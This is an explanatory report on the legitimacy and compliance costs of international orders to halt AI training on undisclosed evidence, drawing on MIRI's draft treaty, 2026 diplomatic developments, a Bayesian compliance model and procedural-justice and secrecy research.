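# Legitimacy and Compliance Costs of AI Training Halts Based on Undisclosed Evidence

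## What is a training halt on undisclosed evidence?

A training halt is an order to stop training an AI model or a class of models, or not to start. The body that gives the order is the issuer. It first reaches a trigger finding, the official conclusion that a model has a capability that justifies a halt. The evidence is undisclosed when the issuer announces the finding and the order but withholds some or all of the supporting material, so that those who must obey, or the public, cannot check it.

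No international body has ever ordered such a halt, and none has the power to. The problem is still practical, because the best evidence for a halt may be an intelligence report or instructions for making a weapon, and the issuer would find either very hard to publish.

### Counting operations and judging capabilities

Training adjusts the internal numbers of an AI model, called its parameters or weights, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. A training run is one such computation. It can be pre-training, in which a developer builds a model's general abilities from scratch, or post-training, in which the developer refines the result. A frontier run aims to produce one of the most capable models of its day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from a team led by the research organisation RAND, puts the scale of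 such a run at thousands of AI chips working for several months. A halt is conceivable only because of this scale, which requires somebody to buy, house and power so many chips.

One way to decide when to halt training is to limit the amount of computation a run may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs) and monitor any run above 10²². Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction.

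Anyone can do the arithmetic behind a compute trigger. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed they need a little over a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An inspector or a rival government that knows how many chips a building holds and how long they ran can therefore calculate the maximum size of any training run there without learning what the model can do.

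The weakness of a compute limit is that it only indirectly restricts the capabilities people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use compute as a proxy because, they concede, no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵.

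A capability trigger targets the danger directly, and applying it requires judgement. Baker and colleagues give examples of a compute rule (the developer trained the model with fewer than X operations) and a capability rule (the model scores below Y on a specific test of risk). Inspectors could in principle verify either, but Baker and colleagues stress that whether the rule achieves its purpose needs a separate analysis. For a capability rule, that analysis takes most of the effort. Someone has to choose the test, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and set the score that counts as dangerous. If the model is only partly trained, someone also has to guess what it could do after further training. Two competent teams can disagree about the same results, so those told to halt will ask to see them.

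The two kinds of trigger can overlap. In MIRI's draft, the head of the proposed agency can change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and the change holds for thirty days before the governing council has to approve it. Developers would know the new threshold, but the reason for the change might be secret.

### Why an issuer would withhold its evidence

The most familiar reason for withholding evidence is to protect intelligence sources. If an employee of a laboratory secretly passed internal test results to a foreign government, which then passed them to the issuer, publication could expose the employee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, already works with such material. Scher and colleagues note that member states gave it satellite imagery and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium.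 They also describe the "third party rule" common among intelligence services, under which a recipient may not pass on shared information, perhaps not even to an oversight body, without the permission of the service that supplied it. An issuer bound by that rule could not decide on its own to disclose its evidence.

Some evidence is dangerous in itself. If testers find that a model gives working instructions for making a virus more lethal, the most convincing proof is the instructions. American nuclear law handles a similar problem by treating certain information as "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making atomic weapons are restricted from the moment they exist, even if a private company or citizen produced them, unless the government releases them. No court has fully tested the doctrine. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing what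 the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case as moot.

Evidence may also be withheld to protect trade secrets. MIRI's draft would require developers to report all training code and data for any monitored run. If inspectors are alarmed by a new training method that makes a model improve unusually fast, the evidence is also the developer's most valuable property, and publishing it would give rivals the same dangerous method.

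These reasons call for keeping the evidence from different people. A developer already knows its own trade secrets, so when a halt rests on them, the evidence is hidden mainly from competitors and the public. Intelligence may have to be kept from the developer itself. An issuer could show hazardous test results to a few trusted experts from many countries, but hardly to a newspaper. If an issuer gives only "security" as its ground, others cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

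### Legitimacy, compliance and four audiences

Political scientists commonly use "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among those affected by a decision, that the issuer has the right to make it and that they should obey. This belief is separate from whether the halt is morally justified, since people may distrust a well-founded order or trust a mistaken one. Compliance means stopping the chips and keeping them stopped. A company may comply with an order it thinks absurd because it fears sanctions, and a government may respect the issuer but let a run continue because it suspects that a rival is doing the same.

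The compliance cost of secrecy is the extra enforcement, inducement, delay or defection that results from withholding the evidence for a halt order. A halt that cost a company billions of dollars would meet resistance even if all the evidence were disclosed, and that part of the resistance is not an argument against secrecy. The compliance cost can also include over-compliance, where developers stop more than the order requires because they cannot tell what it covers.

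Four audiences have to accept the order: states, developers, scientists and the public. MIRI's draft places its legal obligations on governments, each of which undertakes to prevent prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction, so a halt reaches a company only if its government passes it on. Developers run the machines and know their own models better than any inspector does. Scientists can strengthen or weaken the finding's credibility, and few of them work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and the draft relies on such people as interviewees and whistleblowers. The public can't stop the training directly, but voters and consumers can reward a government for obeying or refusing.

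### The pause power in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's text is the most useful concrete model because it combines published compute limits with a power to halt training because of a model's capabilities. It sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, to oversee a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that would run the system day to day. Article IV bans training above 10²⁴ operations unless the CTB authorises an exception. A developer training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must report the run in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. During the run, the CTB can demand checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model.

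If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause of "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers it safe to continue. Neither Article IV nor the definitions in Article II explain what counts as worrisome, and the details of monitoring are left to a later annex. The pause has no expiry date. Because it can cover a class of runs, it can bind developers whose own models have shown nothing alarming because of evidence from another developer's model.

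Another version of the draft treaty partly answers what the agency must show to those it stops. The agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it determines that a run violates the treaty, in which case it must give all parties "sufficient information" to judge whether a violation occurred. But the agency can order a pause without finding a violation. A developer can report its run, obtain approval, stay under the limit, use only permitted methods and still end up with a model that frightens the inspectors. The duty to inform would not arise in that case, even though outsiders would find such an order the hardest to understand.

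The version that Scher and colleagues published as a paper drops the duty. Article IV instead directs the agency to share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and Article X forbids it to filter or withhold anything from those two. The Executive Council may invite selected other states to its deliberations and give them sensitive material for that purpose, but it does not have to.

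Suppose a company in South Korea, a party without a seat on the council, has an approved run that has reached 5 × 10²³ operations when the agency pauses it along with every other run that uses the same technique. The company has its own code and checkpoints, but Article IV gives it no right to the agency's test results or to a statement of reasons, and its government has no such right either. A Canadian company covered by the same order has even less information, because it never had the model that raised the concern. South Korea could raise a concern under the dispute procedure in Article XI, but the deadlines there, 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify, apply to complaints against another state, and the agency is not a state. If the matter goes to the council, the council supplies whatever the United States and China decide is "appropriate information".

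Each of those two governments can also veto the agency's decisions. If the agency orders an American company to pause, the U.S. government has therefore seen all the evidence and can cancel the order. The South Korean government has no power to cancel the order against the South Korean company and may not have seen any of the evidence.

Scher and colleagues favor this arrangement because they want an agency that can act fast, and they doubt that intelligence services would share what they know with a body that leaks. Giving two rivals full access also provides some check. If China and the United States both see the evidence for stopping a run and neither uses its veto, a third state has some reason to believe that the evidence is good. It has less reason if it suspects that the two leaders in AI share an interest in keeping everyone else behind, and the draft gives it no way to find out whether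 that suspicion is right.

The draft has limits as a model for a halt today. Its pause power would mostly apply to runs below 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, already took about 3 × 10²⁴. A pause under the treaty would therefore interrupt fairly small projects in countries that had agreed in advance to stop frontier training. An order against a frontier run today would disrupt a much larger investment, without that prior agreement.

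### The state of international proposals in December 2026

There are proposals but no agreement. When MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, its abstract still said that the political will for such an agreement did not exist (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026).

The United Nations has built forums for discussion. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with a second session due in New York in May 2027. A 40-member scientific panel reported to it, and its co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because, they said, this would politicise the panel's evidence. A body that declines to recommend policy might one day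 supply facts for a trigger finding, but it would not order a halt. China has persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

The closest thing to an international capability trigger is a proposal in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Before convening states, such an institution would have to establish that a model had crossed a threshold, which would raise all the evidence problems described above. Earlier that month, the heads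 of several AI companies had proposed their own slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have made some progress on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents after a summit in Washington in September, but reported no major breakthroughs. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A less detailed report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said the two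 agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned one specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That understanding does not cover the training of models.

National governments have gone further by themselves. Tanner and colleagues describe a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Designation brings only voluntary access, and the order disclaims any licensing. Later that month, the United States suspended two AI models without detailing its reasons. This unilateral suspension is the closest thing so far to a halt on undisclosed evidence.

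## Why would withholding the evidence reduce compliance?

A government that receives a halt order without the evidence behind it can still estimate how likely the issuer is to be right. If it suspects frequent mistakes, or orders that serve the issuer's own members, it will give the announcement little weight. Hiding the evidence may also make the issuer look unfair, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the authority acted fairly. The remedy depends on which effect is stronger. An issuer whose accuracy is in doubt needs a good record and some way of proving it, whereas an issuer that people resent might gain something from hearings and courteous treatment.

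### Judging an order by the issuer's record

The agency in MIRI's draft agreement might pause a South Korean company's training run based on evidence that Washington and Beijing have seen but Seoul has not. A South Korean official could not then examine the danger directly and would have to judge it from the fact that the agency gave the order.

Let p be the chance, before any order, that a run of this kind is dangerous. Let h be the chance that the issuer orders a halt if the danger is real, and f the chance that it orders one if the danger is not real, through error or self-interest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, then gives q, the chance that the danger is real given that the issuer has ordered a halt:

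q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI training. Suppose 10% of runs are dangerous (p = 0.10), and the issuer halts 90% of the dangerous runs (h = 0.9) and 30% of the harmless ones (f = 0.3). Out of 1,000 runs, it halts 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 360 orders are justified, so q = 0.25. If f is 0.05 instead, the issuer halts 45 harmless runs, so 90 of its 135 orders are justified and q = 0.67.

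False alarms matter so much because harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. If the issuer caught every dangerous run, raising h from 0.9 to 1, q would rise only from 0.25 to 0.27 with f still at 0.3. The official's starting opinion also matters, since someone who thinks only 2% of such runs are dangerous would put q at about 0.27 even for the issuer with few false alarms.

Two governments can also assign different values of f to the same issuer. An ally of the issuer's leading members might worry only about honest mistakes and set f at 0.05. A rival might accept that figure for mistakes and add 0.25 for orders meant to hold back its industry. From the same announcement, the ally would conclude that the danger was probably real, and the rival would conclude that it probably was not. If both could examine good evidence, their opinions of the issuer would matter much less.

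### What disbelief costs

Belief alone doesn't settle whether a state obeys. Let L be the loss the state would suffer if the danger is real and training continues, C the cost to it of halting, and s the penalty it expects for refusing. The state complies if

qL + s ≥ C

With L = 100 and C = 40, the government that puts q at 0.25 expects a benefit of 25 from halting, so it will comply only if the penalty for refusing is at least 15. The government that puts q at 0.67 would comply without a penalty, as would a government that had seen convincing evidence and put q close to 1. The penalty of 15 is therefore the compliance cost of secrecy in this example. It drops to zero once f falls to 0.15, which makes q exactly 0.4.

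The same calculation with other halting costs shows who is most likely to resist. The table gives the smallest penalty that secures compliance when L = 100.

| Cost of halting (C) | Convincing evidence disclosed (q = 1) | Evidence withheld, f = 0.05 (q = 0.67) | Evidence withheld, f = 0.3 (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 80 | 0 | 13 | 55 |

A country with no frontier developers has little to lose from a halt and might comply even if it doubts the issuer. A country that hosts leading developers is closer to the bottom row, where withholding the evidence greatly reduces compliance even if the issuer raises few false alarms. Dangerous training runs are also most likely to take place in these countries.

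Some refusals don't come from secrecy, so disclosure would not fix them. If most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other countries, a government might count only a third of it, so that L is about 33. It would then refuse to comply when C is 40, even after seeing perfect proof. A government might also refuse because it expects rivals to keep training, which raises C.

The penalty depends on other states, although the formula assumes the issuer can set it alone. Those states would have to impose the trade restrictions or cut off the supply of chips, which would do them some harm too, and many of them would not have seen the evidence either. If they doubt the finding, they will be reluctant to punish anyone for ignoring it, so secrecy can reduce the penalty an issuer can deliver while increasing the penalty it needs.

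Withholding may also itself be evidence that an order is unjustified. Suppose that an issuer facing a real danger can safely publish its proof half the time and does so whenever it can, while an issuer with a false alarm never publishes because it has no proof. In the example with f = 0.05, only 45 of the 90 justified orders would then rest on undisclosed evidence, along with all 45 unjustified ones, and q for a secret order would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. With f = 0.3, it would fall from 0.25 to 0.14, and the necessary penalty would rise from 15 to about 26. How much observers should infer from the issuer's silence depends on the reason for it. If everyone accepts that a certain kind of proof would always be too hazardous to publish, they learn nothing from its absence. If the issuer cites only "security", they can still suspect that it has no proof.

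A prudent government might set f higher when the claimed danger is more extreme. With L = 1,000, even a q of 0.25 gives an expected benefit of 250, far above the cost of 40, so a government that accepted this value of L would comply despite the secrecy. But an outsider who cannot see the evidence has to take the issuer's word for L as well as for whether the danger is real, and an issuer that wants compliance has a reason to exaggerate. A government that yielded to every secret claim of catastrophe would let anyone who could make such a claim stop its research.

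It is difficult to correct a mistaken estimate of f by counting how many past orders turned out to be justified, because after a successful halt the model is never finished and no disaster occurs to prove the issuer right. If the evidence also stays secret afterwards, a careful issuer and a reckless one may have records that look identical from outside. An independent reviewer could partly solve this problem by reporting how often the evidence supported the order.

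### Why hidden evidence looks unfair

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, started the modern study of procedural justice with experiments on courtroom procedure in the 1970s. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the presentation of evidence and argument. Their main finding was that people in a dispute would willingly let a third party decide if they could still present their own case.

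Thibaut and Walker later turned this into a general theory, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out as a classification of conflicts and procedures. They thought a neutral official should control both the process and the decision when the parties disagree about a fact but share an interest in getting it right. When one side's gain is the other's loss, they wanted the parties to control the evidence and a third party to decide. A training halt involves both kinds of conflict. The issuer will see a factual question about what a model can do, and may think its own experts should answer it in private. The developer stands to lose a large investment, perhaps to a competitor, and will want to contest the evidence, which it cannot do if the evidence is withheld.

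Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six criteria of a fair procedure in 1980. The authority should treat people consistently, suppress bias, use accurate information, allow the correction of errors, represent the concerns of those affected, and respect ethical standards. Secrecy most directly impairs the correction of errors, because a company appealing a finding it hasn't seen can only guess what to argue. Secrecy also weakens representation, because the company can describe its safety measures in general terms but doesn't know which ones the issuer found inadequate.

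Hiding good evidence does not make it less accurate, but it can make a false alarm more likely, because the developer usually knows its model best. If a tester mistook a memorised answer for a real ability, the developer's engineers might spot the error in an afternoon. Excluding them then raises the true f as well as people's estimate of it.

An issuer that keeps its evidence secret may still be consistent and unbiased, but outsiders can't check. It could apply the same standard to an American model and a Chinese one, and nobody without access to both files would know. Secrecy could even help the issuer meet the ethical criterion if the evidence is, for example, a recipe for a deadlier virus, which most people would presumably think it wrong to publish.

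Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation, that procedures matter because people want an authority to hear them and treat them with respect, even when this does not improve their chances of winning. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), people use judgments of procedural justice to gauge their relationship with authorities and the groups those authorities represent. They take fair treatment as a sign that they are full members of the group. By this reasoning, the official in Seoul may resent the pause partly because the agency trusted American and Chinese officials with information that it kept from Koreans. More confidence in the agency's laboratory work would not remove that grievance.

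### Voice, trust and reputation in experiments

In an experiment published in 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value being heard even when they can't influence the decision. They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when their opinion could no longer change it, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of voice, as we would expect if the respect account were right.

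The experiment also varied whether students received information relevant to the task, and those who did rated the procedure as fairer than those who didn't. This bears directly on undisclosed evidence, but the setting was very different from a training halt. The students were rating the fairness of goal-setting with almost nothing at stake, whereas the issuer of a halt needs a company to switch off machines worth billions of dollars.

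Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998), in *When do we need procedural fairness?*, studied when such effects are strongest. In two experiments, they told some participants that an authority could be trusted, told others that it could not, and told a third group nothing about its trustworthiness. They also varied whether participants could voice their opinion. Voice made the most difference in the group that did not know whether to trust the authority. *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects* explains the result as a shortcut in which people who are unsure whether an authority will abuse its power use the fairness of its procedures as a guide.

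This would make procedure most valuable to a new issuer, which has no record to consult and would be hurt most by looking unfair. The effect should be largest among governments and companies that have not made up their minds, because an issuer's close allies would need no persuading and its declared enemies would be hard to win over with a hearing.

In *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) complicate this hopeful picture with two experiments on authorities from a rival group. Many states would see an issuer run by somebody else as such an authority. The researchers asked 128 Swedish students to imagine competing with a colleague from another department for an attractive post, which a manager from the colleague's department would award. They told each student whether the manager often or never favoured that department, whether the candidates could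 argue their case, and whether the student had won the post.

The chance to argue raised willingness to accept the decision from 5.94 to 6.61 on a seven-point scale when the manager had a reputation for fairness, but made no significant difference when the manager had a reputation for bias (6.44 without voice and 6.00 with it). In a laboratory version with another 128 students and a real bonus prize at stake, a fair procedure likewise reduced the students' intention to protest only if the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased. Even the losers in the imaginary office were very willing to accept the decision, averaging 6.02, so the scenario is weak evidence about people seriously inclined to defy an order.

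The two lines of research seem to conflict. Van den Bos and colleagues found that voice mattered less once people knew they could trust the authority, while Ståhl and colleagues found that it mattered only when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. Perhaps such a reputation is weaker than full trust and leaves doubts that a hearing can settle. In any case, Ståhl and colleagues argue that people generally expect outsiders to be biased unless they learn otherwise. If they are right, third countries would start out suspicious of a new issuer dominated by two powers, and might dismiss its hearings as merely for show.

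A belief that the issuer is biased reduces compliance through both routes. It raises f, which lowers q, and it prevents fair procedures from having their usual effect. Ståhl and colleagues cite an experiment by David De Cremer in which an authority evaluated people's test performance. Accurate procedures improved judgments of fairness when participants expected the authority to be unbiased, but not when they expected bias.

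### Do outcomes matter more than procedures?

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) pose the most serious challenge to procedural justice theory in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They ran 28 experiments measuring both how fair people thought a decision was and how willing they were to "accept and comply" with it. They agree that fair procedures make decisions seem fairer and that people are more willing to accept decisions they see as fair. But they argue that changing the procedure has only a small effect on acceptance, because perceived fairness depends only partly on the procedure actually used, and people who dislike an outcome also judge the procedure more harshly.

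One of the experiments recruited 312 adult travellers at Gothenburg's central station. They read about a ban on religious symbols in schools, decided either by local referendum or by expert administrators. On scales from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a full-scale rise in perceived fairness went with a 0.378 rise in acceptance. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect on acceptance, through perceived fairness, of about 0.11. The referendum's total effect on acceptance was 0.097. Getting the result they wanted raised participants' acceptance by 0.397.

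The preferred outcome significantly raised acceptance in all 27 main experiments, while the supposedly fairer procedure did so in seven. A simple average of the total effects is about 0.33 for outcomes and 0.04 for procedures. In a follow-up with 1,001 Swedes on a local ban on begging, a favourable outcome again had a large effect on acceptance (0.416), while the choice between a referendum and a council vote had no significant effect (0.024).

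In most of these experiments, people only imagined a decision, and Ståhl and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people overestimate how much imagined outcomes would sway them. The Swedish field experiments provide a partial check, because the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The average effect of outcomes was lower in the field, at about 0.21 compared with 0.39 in the imagined cases. But the effect of procedures was no larger in the field, averaging only about 0.02. When experts decided how to spend the money, letting students discuss it first made the process seem fairer but left acceptance practically unchanged.

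If the same is true of a halt, a developer who loses a training run would be angry about the loss, and better procedures would do little to reduce that anger. Most of the resistance would then occur even with full disclosure, and the perceived unfairness of secrecy would reduce compliance only slightly.

Two things weaken that conclusion. First, none of the 28 experiments tested hiding the evidence for a decision. They compared respectable ways of deciding, such as referendums, councils and expert bodies, so they are better evidence about improving a decent procedure than about using a suspect one. Second, in one of the seven exceptions, a field experiment, the organisers sometimes interfered in a class vote by forcing a second ballot in favour of the side that had lost. Acceptance was 0.135 higher when they stayed neutral. Of the twelve experiments that varied the details within a single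 way of deciding, this was the only one in which procedure significantly raised acceptance. People seem to react more to signs of bias than to most other details of procedure, which is a problem for an issuer that cannot show it is unbiased.

Research on policing raises a different doubt, about whether fair treatment by the police makes people more likely to obey the law. In their review *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) find many studies in which perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but little evidence that a policy of fairer treatment increases compliance. *The limits of procedural justice* reaches much the same conclusion about three decades of research. Nagin and Telep favour the explanation that people's views of the police reflect a lifetime of history, culture and family influence, which a few polite encounters cannot undo.

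That argument applies fairly well to international bodies. A government's opinion of an issuer led by Washington and Beijing would rest on decades of dealings with both, and one good hearing would hardly change it. Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair policing will reduce robbery or assault, because the laws against such crimes are already widely regarded as legitimate. That reasoning applies less well to training an AI model, because there is no comparable norm against it. A developer who ignores a halt would be doing something that was normal business the day before, so obedience would depend more on respect for the issuer.

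The damage may also appear too late for these experiments to detect. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises research in which outcomes affected people's satisfaction with a decision more than procedures did, while procedures had the greater effect on their opinion of the institution behind it. Esaiasson and colleagues likewise allow that fair arrangements may build trust over the long term. A government might therefore obey a first order based on undisclosed evidence because the penalty is high enough, but think less of the issuer afterwards and demand more proof the next time.

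### From individuals to firms and states

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, many of them students, reacting to decisions about school rules and small prizes. A company has no self-esteem that an authority could hurt. Its directors have lawyers, shareholders and a forecast of what a halt would cost, so they are likely to reason roughly as the inference model describes. Governments also weigh the consequences, and they have intelligence services that can check the issuer's claims.

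Several findings suggest that fair procedures would matter less in these settings than in psychology experiments. Ståhl and colleagues review studies in which people who did not identify with the authority's group cared less about its procedures and more about the result. Few national leaders would see themselves as members of a group led by an international AI agency. *Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007) found that letting people state their views did less to improve their opinion of a procedure when they depended heavily on the authority's decision, because they assumed that the authority might not consider those views. An AI laboratory whose main project is at stake depends on the decision in this way.

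Trust also affects the result. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015) found that people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly to a poor outcome reached through an unfair procedure, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well to a good outcome reached through a fair one. If companies behave the same way, a distrusted issuer would gain little from holding a fair hearing that ends in a halt, and a trusted issuer would have the most goodwill to lose by skipping the hearing. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for such interactions in their own data and found none, so the question remains unsettled.

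How much withholding the evidence reduces compliance could also depend on whether the order covers one company or many. Esaiasson and colleagues distinguish decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit, from policies that affect many people, and they note that most procedural justice research concerns the first kind. Like some psychologists before them, they suggest that procedures may matter less for policies. An order to stop one company's run resembles the refused permit, in that the company expects someone to hear its case. A pause on every run that uses a certain technique is closer to a policy, and companies might judge it mainly by what it costs them.

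Still, people have to carry out whatever a firm or state decides. The compliance condition could include a term for the value they place on obeying an authority they consider fair. If that were worth 5 in the base example, the necessary penalty would fall from 15 to 10. Nobody has estimated this value for a halt, and for a board of directors it may be close to zero. It is probably larger for engineers and civil servants, who do not personally bear most of the losses from halting. MIRI's draft relies on technical staff to report hidden training runs. An engineer who thinks the issuer treated the company unfairly has less reason to report one, and a government that obeyed purely out of fear of sanctions would have little reason to encourage such reports.

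## How does the public react to policies justified by secret intelligence?

A government that passes a halt order on to its companies has to defend it to its voters. Researchers have studied how voters react to official secrecy, usually by asking Americans about foreign policy. Some found that people think more highly of information because it is secret, while others found that people think less of a policy because the government concealed it. A halt based on undisclosed evidence could provoke either reaction.

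### Secret documents seem more reliable

The most encouraging results for an issuer come from *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), named for the rule of thumb that information a government keeps secret must be good. In the first of its three experiments, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

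For the second experiment, the researchers used two real policy papers from 1995. According to *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013), the papers discussed whether the United States should try to prevent Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favoured intervening, and the National Security Council, which advises the president, was against it. Some participants read that the State Department's paper had been classified, and others that the council's had. On average, people rated a paper's information more highly when they thought it had been secret. Because the researchers chose at random which paper to label as classified, differences in quality between the two can't explain the result.

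The third experiment tested whether secrecy affects how people judge decisions as well as documents. Participants read a 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, and learned that the council had used it to make decisions. Some believed the memo had once been secret, and others that it had always been public. Van Boven and Judd's *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* (The New York Times, 2013) reports that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's actions to be wiser. The issuer of a training halt would hope to get similar credit for relying on secret material.

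But the participants could read the declassified memo for themselves, whereas the public would never see the evidence for a halt. The experiment shows that a label can make visible information more impressive, but it doesn't show whether people are impressed by information they can't see.

The reason the label works is also in some doubt. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the findings in a blog post, *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), and several readers replied that they would trust a once-secret paper because officials had written it for each other and not to persuade the public. If they are right, the label signals candour more than expertise, and it would not help the issuer of a halt much, because the announcement is written for the public. Another reader, who had looked at the full study, noted that the researchers chose obscure topics so that participants would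 not already have opinions. Unlike jets for Peru, AI is a topic on which many people already have opinions.

Van Boven and Judd applied their finding to the National Security Agency's phone tracking programme. In 2013, a majority of Americans told pollsters that it was acceptable for the agency to track phone activity in terrorism investigations. The two psychologists suggested that the programme's secrecy might have led people to assume the information was valuable. That is possible, but the poll can't confirm it, since respondents may simply have feared terrorism more than they valued the privacy of their phone records.

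### Secret operations lose some approval

Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tested whether Americans object to secrecy itself. In November 2018 she ran three online experiments, each with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Each participant read about two invented crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. In both, the US government decided to help rebels with a small military force or, in some versions, with money and weapons. The government told the American public about the operation in one story and kept it completely secret in the other.

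Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7. They then learned that no Americans had died, that many civilians had died, and that after a year the operation had either succeeded or failed. After learning this, they rated their approval again. The table shows how much secrecy and success changed the ratings.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome is known | Effect of secrecy after the outcome is known | Effect of success |
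|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret or announced operation | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. The same, with some respondents told that most of the public is opposed | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy that brings no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Before people knew the outcome, secrecy lowered average approval in the first experiment from 4.17, just above the scale's neutral point, to 3.57, just below it. Once they knew the outcome, most of that loss disappeared. Success affected approval several times as much as secrecy did, and Myrick concludes that the public has only a weak preference for transparency. To check whether asking the question twice had exaggerated the importance of success, she gave a fourth sample the whole story at once, and the effect of secrecy was even smaller.

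The shrinking effect suggests that much of the initial objection came from doubt about the results. People who don't know how an operation will end may take secrecy as a bad sign, much as a government may become less confident that a danger is real when the issuer of a training halt hides the evidence. Some dislike of secrecy remained even when respondents knew the results, and it was strongest in the third experiment, where they read that military experts thought secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. An issuer that withholds evidence it could safely publish should expect similar disapproval.

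Myrick's estimates also allow a rough calculation of how much secrecy must improve an operation's chance of success to offset the approval it loses. In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by 0.18 points, holding the outcome constant, and success raised it by 1.20. A secret operation would therefore be as popular on average as an open one if secrecy raised its chance of success by about 15 percentage points (0.18 / 1.20). The figures from the second experiment give about 22 percentage points. Secrecy could easily raise a training halt's chance of success by that much when the proof is itself hazardous.

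But the public has to see the success. Myrick's respondents learned after a year that the dictator had fallen. A successful halt produces no visible proof, so public reaction might stay as it is in the first column of the table, where secrecy does the most harm. Her experiments probably overstate the damage in one respect, because the government in them concealed the entire operation, while the issuer of a halt would announce the order and conceal only the evidence.

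A German experiment comes closer to that arrangement because the public knows about a decision but not how the negotiators reached it. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, surveyed 2,575 people from a representative panel in July 2017. Respondents read about an invented agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment, with one likely benefit and one possible drawback. Some read that negotiators had published every proposal online immediately. Others read that the public had no access to the negotiations and saw only the results afterward. A third group read nothing about the process.

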